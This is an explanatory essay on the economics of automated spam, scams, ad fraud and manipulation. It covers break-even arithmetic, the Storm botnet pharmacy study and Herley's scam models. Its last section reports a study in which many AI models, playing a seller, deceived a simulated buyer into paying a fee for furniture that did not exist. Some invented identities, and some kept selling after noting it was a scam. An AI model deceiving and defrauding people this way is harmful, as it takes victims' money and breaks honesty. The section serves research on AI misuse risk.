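# The economics of automated spam and manipulation, and what AI agents change

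## What automated abuse is and who pays for it

Automated abuse is the large-scale use of software to take money or attention from people who never agreed to give it. Junk email is the oldest familiar form. Other forms include fake clicks on advertisements, web pages that exist only to catch search traffic, reviews by people who never bought the product, and text messages from scammers posing as a bank. Some of this abuse is motivated by politics or spite, but much of it is business. The operators pay for servers, accounts, phone numbers and sometimes staff, and continue as long as income exceeds cost.

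Nearly every such business, including an ordinary slideshow site, involves the same four parties. A reader finishes a news article and taps a link that promises to show what some child actors look like today. The link opens a site that spreads twenty photographs over twenty screens, with several ads on each. The slideshow's owner is the *operator*, who runs the campaign and keeps its profit. The reader is the *target*. The *payer*, whose money ends up with the operator, might be a car insurer whose ad loaded on one of the screens. The *intermediaries* are the news site that rented out space for the link and the ad network that sold the insurer ad space in the slideshow. People in advertising call the slideshow a made-for-advertising site, meaning a website that exists to show as many ads as possible to visitors its owner has bought cheaply.

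The reader has lost three minutes and the insurer a fraction of a cent, so neither is likely to complain. In other schemes the target and the payer are the same person, such as someone who receives a text about an unpaid parcel fee and types in a card number. The thousands who delete the same text are only targets. The time they lose and the filtering they have to do are an externality, a burden that an activity puts on people who have no part in it. An archived version of Wikipedia's *Email spam* gives an estimate on the order of $100 billion for the cost of spam to businesses in 2007.

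### Five kinds of abuse

Professional spam blockers use the word "spam" more strictly than other people do. Spamhaus, an organisation that compiles blocklists for filtering email, defines it as "Unsolicited Bulk Email", and a message must be both unsolicited and bulk to qualify. A job enquiry isn't spam because it isn't sent in bulk, and a newsletter isn't spam if its readers signed up for it. No fixed number makes a mailing bulk, according to *The working definition of spam*, a set of university course notes. The content doesn't matter either, so an advert, a begging letter and an offer of a free lunch are all spam if they were sent in bulk to people who had not given permission.

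A scam is defined by its content, in which the operator lies about who is asking for money or what the money will buy. It need not involve spam, since a fraudster may spend six months courting one widower. A truthful advert sent to a million strangers is spam but not a scam.

Invalid traffic is a term from advertising, where advertisers pay by the number of views or clicks. The *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum* (2020), published by the Media Rating Council, the US body that accredits ad-measurement companies, applies the term to traffic that fails set quality criteria or otherwise isn't legitimate traffic that should be counted. In practice that means ad views and clicks that do not come from a person with genuine interest. Routine checks, such as lists of known data centres, are enough to find the "general" sort. Much of it is innocent, such as visits from search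 engine crawlers, which have to load pages to index them. The "sophisticated" sort takes substantial analysis to find. It includes bots that pass for people, hijacked phones, ads hidden behind other ads, and click farms, where people click under direction. The slideshow's traffic may still count as valid, because real people visited it and tapped the link, even if the insurer gained little from them.

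Fake engagement means likes, follows, plays and reviews that look like honest opinion but come from bots or paid accounts. It misleads other people, and the software that ranks things for them, about what is popular or good, whereas invalid traffic inflates a number on an advertiser's bill. One bot playing a video can do both. The Media Rating Council rules barely cover fake engagement. They count paid promotion of a business without its knowledge as invalid, but that entry leaves out promotion the business paid for itself, such as a restaurant buying its own five-star reviews.

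Search spam consists of pages or links made mainly to gain a ranking. Google defines spam as "techniques used to deceive users or manipulate our Search systems", and its definition now also covers attempts to manipulate AI-written answers in its search results. One of its examples is casino content on an elementary school's old web address, which still has the school's good reputation. Email can be classed as spam based on whether the recipient consented to it, but that test doesn't work for search spam because the user was searching for results.

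These meanings have all changed over time. Gary Thuerk was reprimanded for sending the first spam email, to 600 people, in 1978. By 2003 the definition of spam was in dispute, and Spamhaus' *The Spam Definition and Legalization Game* (2003) complained that spammers were defining it as "that which we do not send". Google's rule on mass-produced pages used to cover automatically generated content. Then language models made fluent text almost free to produce, and light editing could disguise its origin. In response, Google changed the test in March 2024 from how the pages were made to what they were for, as Rijo's *Explaining Scaled Content Abuse* (2026) recounts. A year later, Google reworded its general definition of spam from a kind of web content to a kind of technique, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Goes After Spam Practices vs Spam Content* (2025).

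### Who pays

The five kinds describe what an operator does, but the source of the money is more useful for understanding the economics.

| Payer | What the payer means to buy | How the money reaches the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisers and royalty pools | Attention from real people | A small sum for each ad view, click or song play |
| People sent by a ranking | The best answer to their search | A purchase, or a commission on one |
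| Clients and customers | Reputation or reach (clients), a real product (customers) | A fee for reviews, followers or messages, or the price of the product |
| Victims | Something that does not exist, or is not what it seems | A direct payment |

A royalty pool is the share of a music service's income that the service divides among rights holders according to plays. A fake play therefore takes money from other musicians, while the listener's subscription costs the same as before. Advertisers' losses are also spread among many of them. Alliance for Audited Media's *What Advertisers and Publishers Should Know about the New Study* describes research by the Association of National Advertisers and TAG TrustNet, which found that "AI slop", cheap machine-made content, may take as much as 2.4% of what advertisers spend through automated auctions on the open web. Slop is not the same as fraud, but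 the figure gives some idea of how much advertisers can lose without any one of them noticing.

Different people can pay for the same kind of abuse. A spam email may sell a customer real pills or charge a victim for pills that don't exist. A worthless page that ranks well may make money from what its visitors buy or from the ads around the text. If it relies on ads, advertisers pay for it, and its economics resemble the slideshow's.

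Payers also differ in how much they know. The insurer does not know it is paying for screen nine. A hotel that orders fifty reviews knows what it has bought and will not report the supplier, so nobody can rely on payers' complaints to expose fake reviews.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Selling is a form of influence, and most of it is legitimate, so we need a test to separate ordinary sales pitches from abusive ones. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses "persuasion" for any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does, and divides it by method. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons, and works only if they hold up when the person examines them. Manipulation, which includes deception, avoids that scrutiny by misrepresenting the facts or exploiting a bias. Coercion, which forcibly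 restricts a person's options, is separate.

A vet who writes to tell an owner that their dog's vaccination lapsed in March is persuading them, but falsely adding that only two appointments remain would be manipulation, even though the injection is just as good for the dog.

Many cases are less clear than that, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the distinction contentious in practice. The difficulty is partly philosophical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts the main theories into those that define manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure, and gives counterexamples to each. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, and peer pressure need not involve any false belief, yet people ordinarily call both manipulation. Some philosophers have concluded that no definition will fit every case. Joel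 Rudinow's 1978 definition, deception or playing on a supposed weakness, covers most commercial abuse, including the forged parcel notice and a chatbot that exploits a lonely man's affection without telling him anything untrue.

It is also unclear whether that chatbot can be said to manipulate, since it may have no intentions. Its operator may have told it only to make the sale, with the emotional pressure emerging along the way. Philosophers have proposed that manipulation needs no intent, that machines only do something "manipulation-like", and that the fault lies with a designer who took too little care, but the operator keeps the money in each case.

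Akbulut and colleagues distinguish harm in the process of manipulation, which occurs even when the target sees through the trick, from harm in its outcome. The EU's AI Act is closer to the second, since it bans manipulative techniques only where they cause significant harm or are likely to. An operator also earns only from outcomes, so a campaign that uses many manipulative tactics is not necessarily profitable. In the DeepMind experiments, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, how often the AI model used such tactics did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds.

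### What an agent is

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying such systems, lists four features: the system keeps its state from one interaction to the next, makes multi-step plans towards a goal, uses outside tools and services, and acts without a human approving every move. Software that finds likely buyers, writes to them, answers their questions and books the meeting is an agent, while a chatbot that drafts a sales letter on request is not. What an agent can do in the world depends on its tools, which *How are AI agents used?* (2026) treats separately from how well it can plan. For example, even a very capable model cannot send email without access to an email account.

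The older tool of automated abuse is the scripted bot, which repeats steps that a programmer wrote in advance. The script usually fails if a web page changes its layout or a person replies with an unexpected question. Agentic systems work towards a goal without such a script, and *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) defines them by this ability.

Until recently, an operator who needed flexibility had to hire people. Hired workers can handle surprises, as agents can, but they expect wages, get tired, and may quit or go to the police. With an agent, the operator pays for computing time instead. In practice, scripts, agents and hired workers overlap. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, sets out scales that run from a single automated task to work with no human oversight, and notes that most agents are not fully autonomous. One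 campaign could easily use a script for the first mailing, an agent for the replies, and a person to handle the payment.

### Four hard cases

Suppose an agent researches ten thousand small firms and sends each a different, truthful, unsolicited email offering bookkeeping software that the firm might well need. The emails aren't a scam, and they aren't manipulation as long as the agent doesn't pose as an old acquaintance. Whether they are spam depends on whether they count as "bulk". Spamhaus requires bulk email to have "substantively identical content", and its technical definition requires the recipient's identity and context to be irrelevant to the message. Emails that each discuss the recipient's own business arguably meet neither condition, so on a literal reading they are not spam. They would be spam if the agent only personalised the first line above a standard pitch.

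The Interactive Advertising Bureau and its partners once settled on a broader definition, commercial email sent without an existing business relationship or prior informed consent, which covers all ten thousand. MediaPost's *Industry Group Splits With Madison Avenue Over Meaning Of Spam* reported that the Direct Marketing Association issued its own statement, which contained no definition. According to CircleID, the working definition at large mailbox providers is often "mail our users complain about". A defender of the agent can fairly reply that a good salesperson also sends relevant, honest offers, but a salesperson could write perhaps thirty a day, and that limit protected inboxes without a rule. Requiring identical content made sense when sending in bulk meant sending copies.

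A content farm staffed by people is an easier case. Two hundred freelancers might write thin articles on whatever the public is searching for. Google's policy on "scaled content abuse" applies to mass-produced pages of little value whose main purpose is to manipulate rankings, "no matter how it's created", so using human writers doesn't exempt the farm. Value and purpose are still matters of judgement. Rijo points out that Google has never published a page count or publishing rate that triggers the policy, and an article most readers find useless may be the only plain-language guide to fixing a boiler that someone else can find. The farm's ad views can also be valid traffic, because real people read the pages. Google bars its own ads from pages that break its search rules, but the companies that vet ad space for buyers apply their own standards, so advertisers may accept a farm that a search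 engine treats as spam.

In the third case, a woman asks her AI assistant to find walking boots, and it opens a review page with fourteen ads on it. Under the 2020 rules this is automated browsing, so the views are invalid and should not be billed. Google likewise filters out ad clicks that it identifies as non-human and does not charge for them. But no one has cheated, and there is no operator. Integral Ad Science, which checks traffic for advertisers, told Digiday in *When bots look like buyers* that it reports such agents as general invalid traffic, not fraud. Advertisers do not always make this distinction. One mid-sized advertiser withdrew all its spending from the online magazine Salon after a report from the same firm raised concerns about invalid traffic. A strategist working for Salon attributed that traffic to a spike in agent visits.

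*Advertising's next audience isn't human*, an opinion piece in AdExchanger, argues for separating trusted agents that act for real people from wasteful or fraudulent machines. That seems right, since the woman may well buy the boots, but the advertiser can still object that no person saw the ad. The Media Rating Council's *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement* (2026) lists "human-involved" agents among its grey areas. *Media Rating Council sets Q1 2027 draft for first AI measurement standards* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the first draft rules will go out for public comment in early 2027. Any rule will have to account for the possibility that a site owner could send agents to load the same fourteen ads for profit. That would be sophisticated invalid traffic, though the page view itself might look identical.

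Finally, a payroll software company publishes "The ten best payroll tools" and puts its own product first. One list is too few pages to count as scaled content abuse, so the case falls under Google's general definition and depends on whether the list is deceptive and why the company published it. If the company's name is at the top and the criteria are honest, readers can discount the ranking as they would any advert, and the page is persuasion. If the page describes tests that nobody ran, or hides who owns it, it is manipulation by almost any account. People disagree about an honest list that the company wrote mainly for AI systems to read. A chatbot may repeat the ranking without saying whose it was, so the buyer doesn't learn that the company ranked its own product, even though the company told no lie. Google's wording is broad enough to cover this as an attempt to manipulate AI answers,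 and broad enough to worry any business that writes about its own products in the hope of appearing in search results.

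## The break-even rate of an abusive campaign

The simplest way to compare the income and cost of a message-based abusive campaign is to calculate the average profit per message. Nearly all messages earn nothing, so the few that earn something have to cover the cost of the rest.

### Profit on one message

In a scam that texts people about an unpaid parcel fee, phone carriers block some of the texts, so only a share *d* arrives. Of the people who receive one, a share *c* (the conversion rate) pay. Each payment leaves the operator a margin *m* after commissions, refunds and the cost of getting the money out of the banking system. Each text sent therefore brings in *d* × *c* × *m* on average.

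On the other side, generating and sending a text costs *g*. The operator also needs accounts to send from, in this case phone numbers, and carriers keep shutting them down. If a number costs *a* and completes *n* texts in its lifetime, it adds *a*/*n* to the cost of each one. So:

profit per message = *d·c·m* − (*g* + *a/n*)

The campaign also has fixed costs, because someone has to build the fake payment page and keep it online whether it collects from one victim or a thousand.

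Setting the profit to zero and solving for *c* gives the break-even rate:

break-even rate = (*g* + *a/n*) / (*d·m*)

Suppose that 60% of texts arrive, each victim yields $200, sending a text costs one cent, and a phone number costs $5 and lasts for 100 texts. Each text then costs six cents in total, and the break-even rate is 0.06 / (0.6 × 200), or one payment per 2,000 delivered texts. If one recipient in 1,000 pays, the operator profits six cents per text sent and recovers fixed costs of $3,000 after 50,000 texts. If only one in 3,000 pays, the operator loses two cents per text, so sending more increases the loss.

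Five of those six cents go on phone numbers. If writing and sending the texts became free, the break-even rate would fall only to one in 2,400. Doubling the life of each number, with texts still at a cent each, would lower it to about one in 3,400. Phone numbers are the binding cost in this example, meaning the cost that limits how far the campaign can grow, so lowering the others changes little. It therefore helps to keep *g* and *a/n* separate, because AI agents may cut *g* a great deal, while *a/n* depends largely on how fast carriers and platforms detect abuse.

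The cost that limits a campaign can also come from a step other than sending messages. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, by Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley, describes one such case. Thieves can steal bank passwords in bulk, but banks reverse most fraudulent transfers once they discover them. So the thieves recruit "money mules", who accept a reversible transfer and send the money on in a form that can't be reversed. Each mule can handle only one or two transfers before they start to bounce. The supply of mules therefore limits how much thieves can steal, and cheaper phishing emails don't help a thief who is short of mules. Herley thinks this shortage explains why stolen credentials reportedly sell for fractions of a penny on the dollar.

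Sending a message costs very little, but not nothing. Herley argues that if attacks cost nothing, criminals would attack everyone all the time, and there would be far more spam than there is. Still, a very small cost greatly lowers the response rate a campaign needs to break even. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) cites rough estimates of $250 to $1,000 for producing and delivering a thousand pieces of direct mail. At 25 cents a letter and a margin of $50 per sale, the sender needs one sale per 200 letters. Response rates for direct mail averaged about 2%, so this was achievable, but only if senders chose recipients with some care. An email campaign that costs $50 per million messages, with the same margin and perfect delivery, needs one sale per million.

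### Sales from inside a working botnet

Outsiders can estimate most of the terms in the formula. Spam services advertise their prices, and sellers of dubious pills publish the commissions they pay. The conversion rate is much harder to estimate because it depends on what hundreds of millions of people do with an unwanted email. Before 2008, the best-known figure came from a *Wall Street Journal* investigation of a single spammer, who reported a rate of 0.00036, or about one sale per 2,800 messages. In the same period, an IBM security specialist told reporters that the Storm botnet earned "millions and millions of dollars every day" from spam.

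A botnet is a network of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely. In the Storm botnet, a few master servers issued orders, "proxy" machines relayed them, and "worker" machines sent the spam. Each order contained an email template, a list of addresses and a list of web links to insert.

Kanich and colleagues let Storm infect eight of their own machines in a controlled environment, and these became proxies. As Storm's instructions to its workers passed through, the team's software replaced the links in the spam with links to copies of Storm's websites that the researchers had built. The workers would have sent the same emails anyway, using another proxy, so nobody received extra spam, and people who clicked landed on a harmless page. The copy of Storm's pharmacy let visitors fill a basket, then returned an error at checkout without asking for a name or card number. The team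 counted each attempt to check out as a sale. It also had to exclude automated visitors, because security companies follow the links in spam too. Addresses that the team had identified as crawlers made 87% of requests to the pharmacy site, excluding requests for images.

The pharmacy campaign ran for 26 days in March and April 2008, on 19 of which Storm was actively sending it.

| Stage | Number | What survived from the previous known stage |
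|---|---|---|
| Emails on the workers' lists | 347,590,389 | |
| Emails accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 23.8% |
| Emails that reached an inbox | Unknown | |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 1 per 7,900 accepted emails |
| Attempts to buy | 28 | 1 per 376 visits |

Three quarters of the emails were never delivered, because the address was invalid or the mail server refused the sender. The largest loss came next, between the mail server and the website, and includes both emails that filters caught and emails that people saw and ignored. The team could not separate the two for Storm's whole list, but it did have test accounts with the big providers. At Gmail about seven emails in 100,000 reached the inbox, and at Hotmail none did. But many small mail domains appeared to have no effective filtering, and together they had many users.

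In the formula, *d* was 0.238 and *c* was about one in three million. Kanich and colleagues report a lower conversion rate, 0.0000081%, because they count sales as a share of all the emails on the list. Their rate is *d* × *c*, or one sale per 12.4 million emails.

Two smaller campaigns in the same study offered a supposed electronic postcard, which in Storm's version infected the visitor's computer. The researchers substituted a harmless program that reported back when someone ran it. About one visitor in twelve, 541 in all, ran the program. People who followed a link in spam were therefore far less likely to pay for something than to run a free download.

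The 28 baskets totaled $2,731.88, just under $98 each, and all but one contained male-enhancement products. Revenue was a little over $100 a day, or about $140 on days when the campaign was active. The researchers' proxies handled roughly 1.5% of Storm's workers, so the whole campaign probably took in about $7,000 a day, or $9,500 on active days. Kanich and colleagues extrapolate this to $3.5 million a year, assuming that Storm sent the spam every day at the active rate. The average over all 26 days would give closer to $2.6 million. Either way, the total was a tiny fraction of "millions every day". Herley cites a similar sum for another botnet, which sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 and apparently earned its owners $2.7 million.

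The conversion rate is based on only 28 sales. A campaign whose true average was 19 sales, or 40, could easily have produced 28 by chance, so the real rate may have been a third lower or some 40% higher. Some of the 28 would-be buyers might have backed out at the payment page or entered a card that did not work. On the other hand, real pharmacies have repeat customers, whom the researchers could not observe. Kanich and colleagues warn strongly against applying their rates to other campaigns, but people have often quoted the one-in-12-million figure, which comes from one botnet selling one kind of product in the spring of 2008, as the conversion rate of spam in general.

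### Renting and owning

Storm's pharmacy emails brought in $7.86 per million sent. The sender probably kept only part of that, because pill spam usually worked through affiliate programmes, in which one business ran the pharmacy and paid a commission to whoever brought in the customer. Commissions tended to be 40% to 50%. At 50%, the sender would have earned $3.93 per million emails.

Renting a botnet cost far more than that. Kanich and colleagues cite anecdotal reports that the retail price of sending was a little under $80 per million emails. A spammer who paid $80 to promote these pills would have lost about $76 on every million. With a margin of about $49 per sale and 23.8% delivery, the break-even rate at that price is one sale per 145,000 delivered emails. Storm's actual rate was one per three million. Even if the rental service charged only for emails that a mail server accepted, the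 income would have been $16.50 per million accepted, still far below the $80 price. Kanich and colleagues concluded that renting would have made sense only if it were 20 times cheaper.

Storm still kept sending the emails. The most likely explanation, according to Kanich and colleagues, is that its owners ran the pharmacy campaign themselves. The pharmacy emails went to almost exactly the same mix of mail domains as the emails that spread the infection, which only the owners had a reason to send. Both campaigns also used addresses that Storm had collected from infected computers. Storm's smaller campaigns showed neither pattern and may have been paid work for outside clients.

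For an owner, *g* is close to zero, because the victims supply the electricity and bandwidth. The remaining costs are mostly fixed. They include hosting, web addresses and the labour of writing and maintaining the botnet, which the researchers guess takes two or three good programmers. Storm's estimated $1.75 million a year after the affiliate split would comfortably cover these costs. If three programmers cost $200,000 each, the owners would need to send about 150 billion pharmacy emails a year to pay them, roughly a third of what Storm could send at its active rate. A botnet a tenth of Storm's size would earn about $175,000, less than the cost of one programmer. Ownership therefore turns a loss on each message into a small profit, but only for an operator big enough to spread the fixed costs over a very large number of messages.

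Sending a million pharmacy emails costs the owner close to $80 in lost rent only if a client would have rented that capacity at that price. To break even, the client would have needed a product that earned about twenty times as much per email as these pills did, and there may not have been many such clients. Kanich and colleagues similarly suspect that the rental market was too small and inefficient to produce competitive prices.

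Owners still have to replace machines, which is the *a/n* term. Herley reports that sellers of infected computers charged around $100 to $180 per thousand in developed countries, or 10 to 18 cents each. A machine earning $3.93 per million emails has to send 25,000 to 46,000 pharmacy emails to repay that price. The workers in the Storm study averaged about 11,000 while connected to the researchers' proxies, though many probably sent more through other proxies before or afterwards. Storm avoided the purchase price by recruiting its own machines through spam, sending 180,000 to 265,000 emails per infection.

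### When every reply costs money

The pharmacy site sold without staff, so a visitor who left without buying cost it almost nothing. Many other scams take work for each person who responds. In the advance-fee scam, a stranger offers the target a share of a hidden fortune and then asks for money to release it. The first email is nearly free to send, but every reply starts a long correspondence, sometimes with phone calls, and most people who reply drop out before paying. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) treats the people who drop out as false positives and works out how they affect the scammer's profit.

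Let *v* be the share of people in a group who would pay if the scammer pursued them. Each of them yields a net gain *G*. Pursuing anyone else costs *C* and yields nothing. The average return per person pursued is *v·G* − (1 − *v*)·*C*, so pursuing the whole group is profitable only if

*v* > *C* / (*G* + *C*)

If 1% of a group would pay, the gain from each payer, *G*, must be more than 99 times the cost of a failed attempt, *C*. Since *G* is net of the cost of the conversation, *G* + *C* is the margin *m* on a sale before deducting that cost. The share of repliers who pay must therefore exceed *C/m*.

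Suppose a conversation costs $20 in labour and a victim pays $1,000, so *v* must exceed 2% for the campaign to profit. A well-written, plausible email to a million people draws 1,000 replies, and ten of those people pay. The scammer takes in $10,000, spends $20,000 on conversations and loses $10,000. A crude email about a dead general and a trunk of cash draws only 100 replies, but six of those people pay. The scammer takes in $6,000, spends $2,000 and makes $4,000. The crude email loses four victims but saves 900 conversations. Popular Science's *Those Nigerian Scam Emails Spin an Outrageous Yarn for a Reason* (2012) quotes Herley as writing that less outlandish wording "would yield lower overall profit" even though more people would answer.

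A scammer might instead send a plausible email and use his judgement to pick the best prospects among the replies. Herley shows how quickly the profit from this falls when payers are rare. In his example, a scammer shown one person who would pay and one who would not can tell which is which 90% of the time, and he gains nine times as much from a success as he loses on a failure. If 10% of people would pay, his most profitable strategy is to pursue about 82% of the payers and 18% of everyone else. If only 1% would pay, it is to pursue 34% of the payers and 1.3% of the rest. Potential victims are then ten times rarer, but actual victims fall by a factor of 24 and profit by a factor of about 30. The scammer also has to learn good judgement from past victims, and he has fewest of them when payers are rare, which is when he needs that judgement most. An absurd email avoids this problem because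 people who wouldn't pay mostly don't reply.

Manual labour greatly raises the break-even rate. The slides *Plight of the Targeted Attacker* (Roitzsch, 2010) start from Storm's pharmacy income, rounded up to $2,800. That sum would pay for 350 million emails if the campaign exactly broke even, or for 386 approaches by a person who spends an hour on each at the minimum wage. To earn the money back from $100 sales, the person would have to succeed with one target in 14. Anyone who works by hand therefore needs much larger payments per victim, a much better list of targets, or both.

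Scammers who rely on larger payments can run out of money waiting for one. Herley considers a scammer who gains 1,000 times what an attempt costs and succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. At $20 an attempt, a scammer who starts with $10,000 has about a 60% chance of running out of money before finding a single victim. He also can't tell whether he is unlucky or has misjudged the business. Scammers with little capital therefore have to be choosier than they would be if they considered only average profit.

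In a web catalogue of scam emails that Herley examined, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named some other West African country, although "Nigerian scam" was already a familiar phrase. This fits his account, but it also fits the simpler explanation that scammers copy old templates that seem to work. The catalogue will also be short of convincing scams, because it consists of emails that people recognised as scams. Herley ran no experiment comparing the takings from crude and polished versions, so his model shows that a crude pitch can be rational, but not that most scammers chose it for that reason.

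Jakobsson (2015) reported in *How Vulnerable Are We To Scams* that advance-fee scams were moving from the crude pitch to more targeted ones, which were believable to more people and raised the yield. This is compatible with Herley's condition, because a scammer who chooses targets well raises *v* before sending the first email and has less need for the email to put off unlikely victims.

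## Whether AI agents make manipulation more profitable

An advance-fee scammer who spends $20 in labour on every reply has to be choosy about whom to answer. An AI agent that could hold the same conversation for a few cents would free him from that, and many warnings about a flood of automated fraud and propaganda rely on this idea. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Writing to targets and talking with them took human labour, and that labour was the binding cost.
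2. Agents do the same work for far less.
3. Agents persuade people about as well as human workers do.
4. No other cost takes labour's place as the limit.
5. So abuse grows, either in volume or in how closely it fits each target.

The conclusion depends on all four preceding claims. There is now good evidence that automated conversation is cheap and persuasive. The claim that no other cost becomes the main limit on profit is much weaker, because durable accounts, people's attention and ways of collecting the money all remain scarce.

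### Where labour was the limit

Labour never limited bulk spam much. The owners of the Storm botnet sent hundreds of millions of emails from templates, and getting the text written for free would have saved them almost nothing. Conversation takes more labour, because somebody has to spend time on each person who answers.

The best evidence comes from romance-baiting, a fraud in which a stranger befriends or courts the target by text message for weeks and then steers them to a fake investment site. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked inside such operations in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficking survivors. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made first contact or kept up the daily chat, working from scripts. The other 13% managed them, ran the technology, laundered the proceeds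 or took over each victim when it was time to extract money. Equipment was cheap by comparison. One former worker said a copy of an investment site, with its source code, cost a little over $200.

Workers also dropped targets who had little money, rarely answered or kept raising doubts. An operation with idle staff would have had less reason to drop them, which suggests that labour limited the business.

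Even if a task occupies a large share of the staff, it may not be the bottleneck. In every account that Gressel and colleagues collected, senior specialists handled the final stage, because a mistake there could waste weeks of preparation. If those specialists are already busy, doubling the number of victims ready for them would mostly lengthen the queue.

### What an agent's conversation costs

Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, tested a shorter fraud, in which a seller offers free furniture online, asks for a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. Squire, who works at the security company F-Secure, told ten widely available AI models to play the seller. Her instructions described the free furniture and the goal of getting the buyer to pay $70, or half of it up front. They didn't call this a scam and included no attempt to bypass the models' safety training. A second copy of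 the same model played the buyer, as one of four characters who all wanted the furniture but needed different amounts of reassurance. Each model had 30 conversations with each character, for a total of 1,200.

In 737 conversations, or 61%, the buyer sent money before anything had arrived, typically by the third turn. The models differed greatly.

| Seller (120 conversations each) | Buyer paid in advance | Seller agreed to payment on delivery | Seller refused or warned the buyer | Buyer walked away |
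|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 104 | 2 | 1 | 13 |
| GLM (Z.ai) | 102 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Kimi (Moonshot) | 99 | 4 | 13 | 3 |
| Nemotron (Nvidia) | 92 | 1 | 0 | 26 |
| GPT (OpenAI) | 90 | 29 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 89 | 12 | 0 | 17 |
| Sonnet (Anthropic) | 78 | 41 | 0 | 0 |
| Muse (Meta) | 58 | 1 | 55 | 6 |
| Opus (Anthropic) | 25 | 88 | 7 | 0 |
| Grok (xAI) | 0 | 0 | 120 | 0 |

Five conversations had no settled outcome, so some rows total less than 120. Grok refused every time. Muse often dropped its role to give the buyer safety advice. Opus rarely refused, but it usually agreed that the buyer would pay only on delivery, which protected the buyer as well as a refusal would have. Squire therefore argues that safety tests should count refusals and also measure what happens to the other party's money.

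Models sometimes committed the fraud even when they recognised it. In 472 conversations, the seller model identified a possible scam in its messages or its reasoning, the text a model produces before it answers. The buyer still paid in 133 of them. In one, Sonnet justified the sale in its reasoning by writing "I do intend to deliver", although it had no furniture to deliver.

Grok's refusals do little to stop an operator, who can use one of the several other models that comply. The refusals would matter more if those models were expensive or hard to get, but anyone can download the weights of some of them.

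Three of the four buyers paid in 87% to 92% of the conversations in which the seller kept selling. The fourth, a guarded buyer who wanted some sign of a real, traceable person, paid in only 21%. Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM got that buyer to pay in 46 of 90 conversations by giving an identity. They made up the identity, because Squire's instructions contained no name or phone number.

These payment rates are weak evidence of how often people would pay. The same model played both parts, so the seller may have succeeded only because the buyer was gullible. The buyer's instructions also stated that it was in a simulation. Buyers played by Muse sometimes dismissed a genuine safety warning as an attempt to hijack their instructions, which few human shoppers would do. Squire tested only the conversation, but a real fraudster must also create marketplace accounts, post listings and set up payment accounts.

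Running both sides of all 1,200 conversations cost $18.12, or about 2.5 cents per payment. A fraudster would pay only for the seller's side, which cost less than half a cent per payment for the four cheapest models and about 13 cents for Opus. Real buyers would surely pay less often. But even if only one conversation in 100 ended in a payment, the cheapest models would cost about 40 cents for each $35 or $70 fee collected.

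All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onwards used ChatGPT in their daily work to polish messages, translate them and draft replies. None reported that AI ran the whole trust-building stage. They said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for access to the models.

Both accounts can be true. A romance lasts for weeks, and a model has to process some record of it for every reply, so each victim costs far more than a three-turn furniture sale. Gressel and colleagues kept that record short in their own agent by using daily summaries and the last 20 messages. The insiders also had strict orders to avoid Chinese models, for fear of government surveillance, which would exclude three of Squire's four cheapest sellers. The interviews with them ended in 2025, a year before her test. Agents therefore clearly undercut a paid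 worker in a short conversation, but forced labour was still cheaper over several weeks when researchers last asked.

Where the price of a conversation does fall, Herley's explanation of absurd scam emails no longer applies. In the earlier example, the crude email earned more than the plausible one because each conversation cost $20. Below about $4.40 a conversation, the plausible email earns more, and at five cents it earns $9,950 while the crude one earns $5,995. The operator would then want to talk to the 900 people the crude email had put off, nearly all of whom would lose time but never pay.

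### How well AI models persuade people

Most experiments on people have tested political persuasion, because researchers can easily ask for someone's opinion before and after a conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 models. In each conversation, the model argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues.

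A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the gap was 52%. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a percentage point on average. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked better than any other strategy, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A small open model became as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o when a second model picked its most persuasive replies, so an operator doesn't need the most expensive system.

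That study compared models with one another. For a human benchmark, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) used real campaign videos. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, they gave 10,417 people one of these videos, a conversation with a chatbot or unrelated material. The chatbots were about as persuasive as the videos, and still were five weeks later in the experiment that included a follow-up.

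Newer models appear to have become more persuasive than campaign ads. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two further experiments with 19,145 people. Chatbots raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower, in-state college fees by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign ad. This was the only direct comparison, because a technical fault replaced the other ad, on the minimum wage, with a blank page. For that issue, the researchers used the ad's effect from their earlier study.

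Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with ordinary people, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, elite debaters and professional canvassers. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of research. The models shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching that included practice against the AI only narrowed the gap to 4.1 points.

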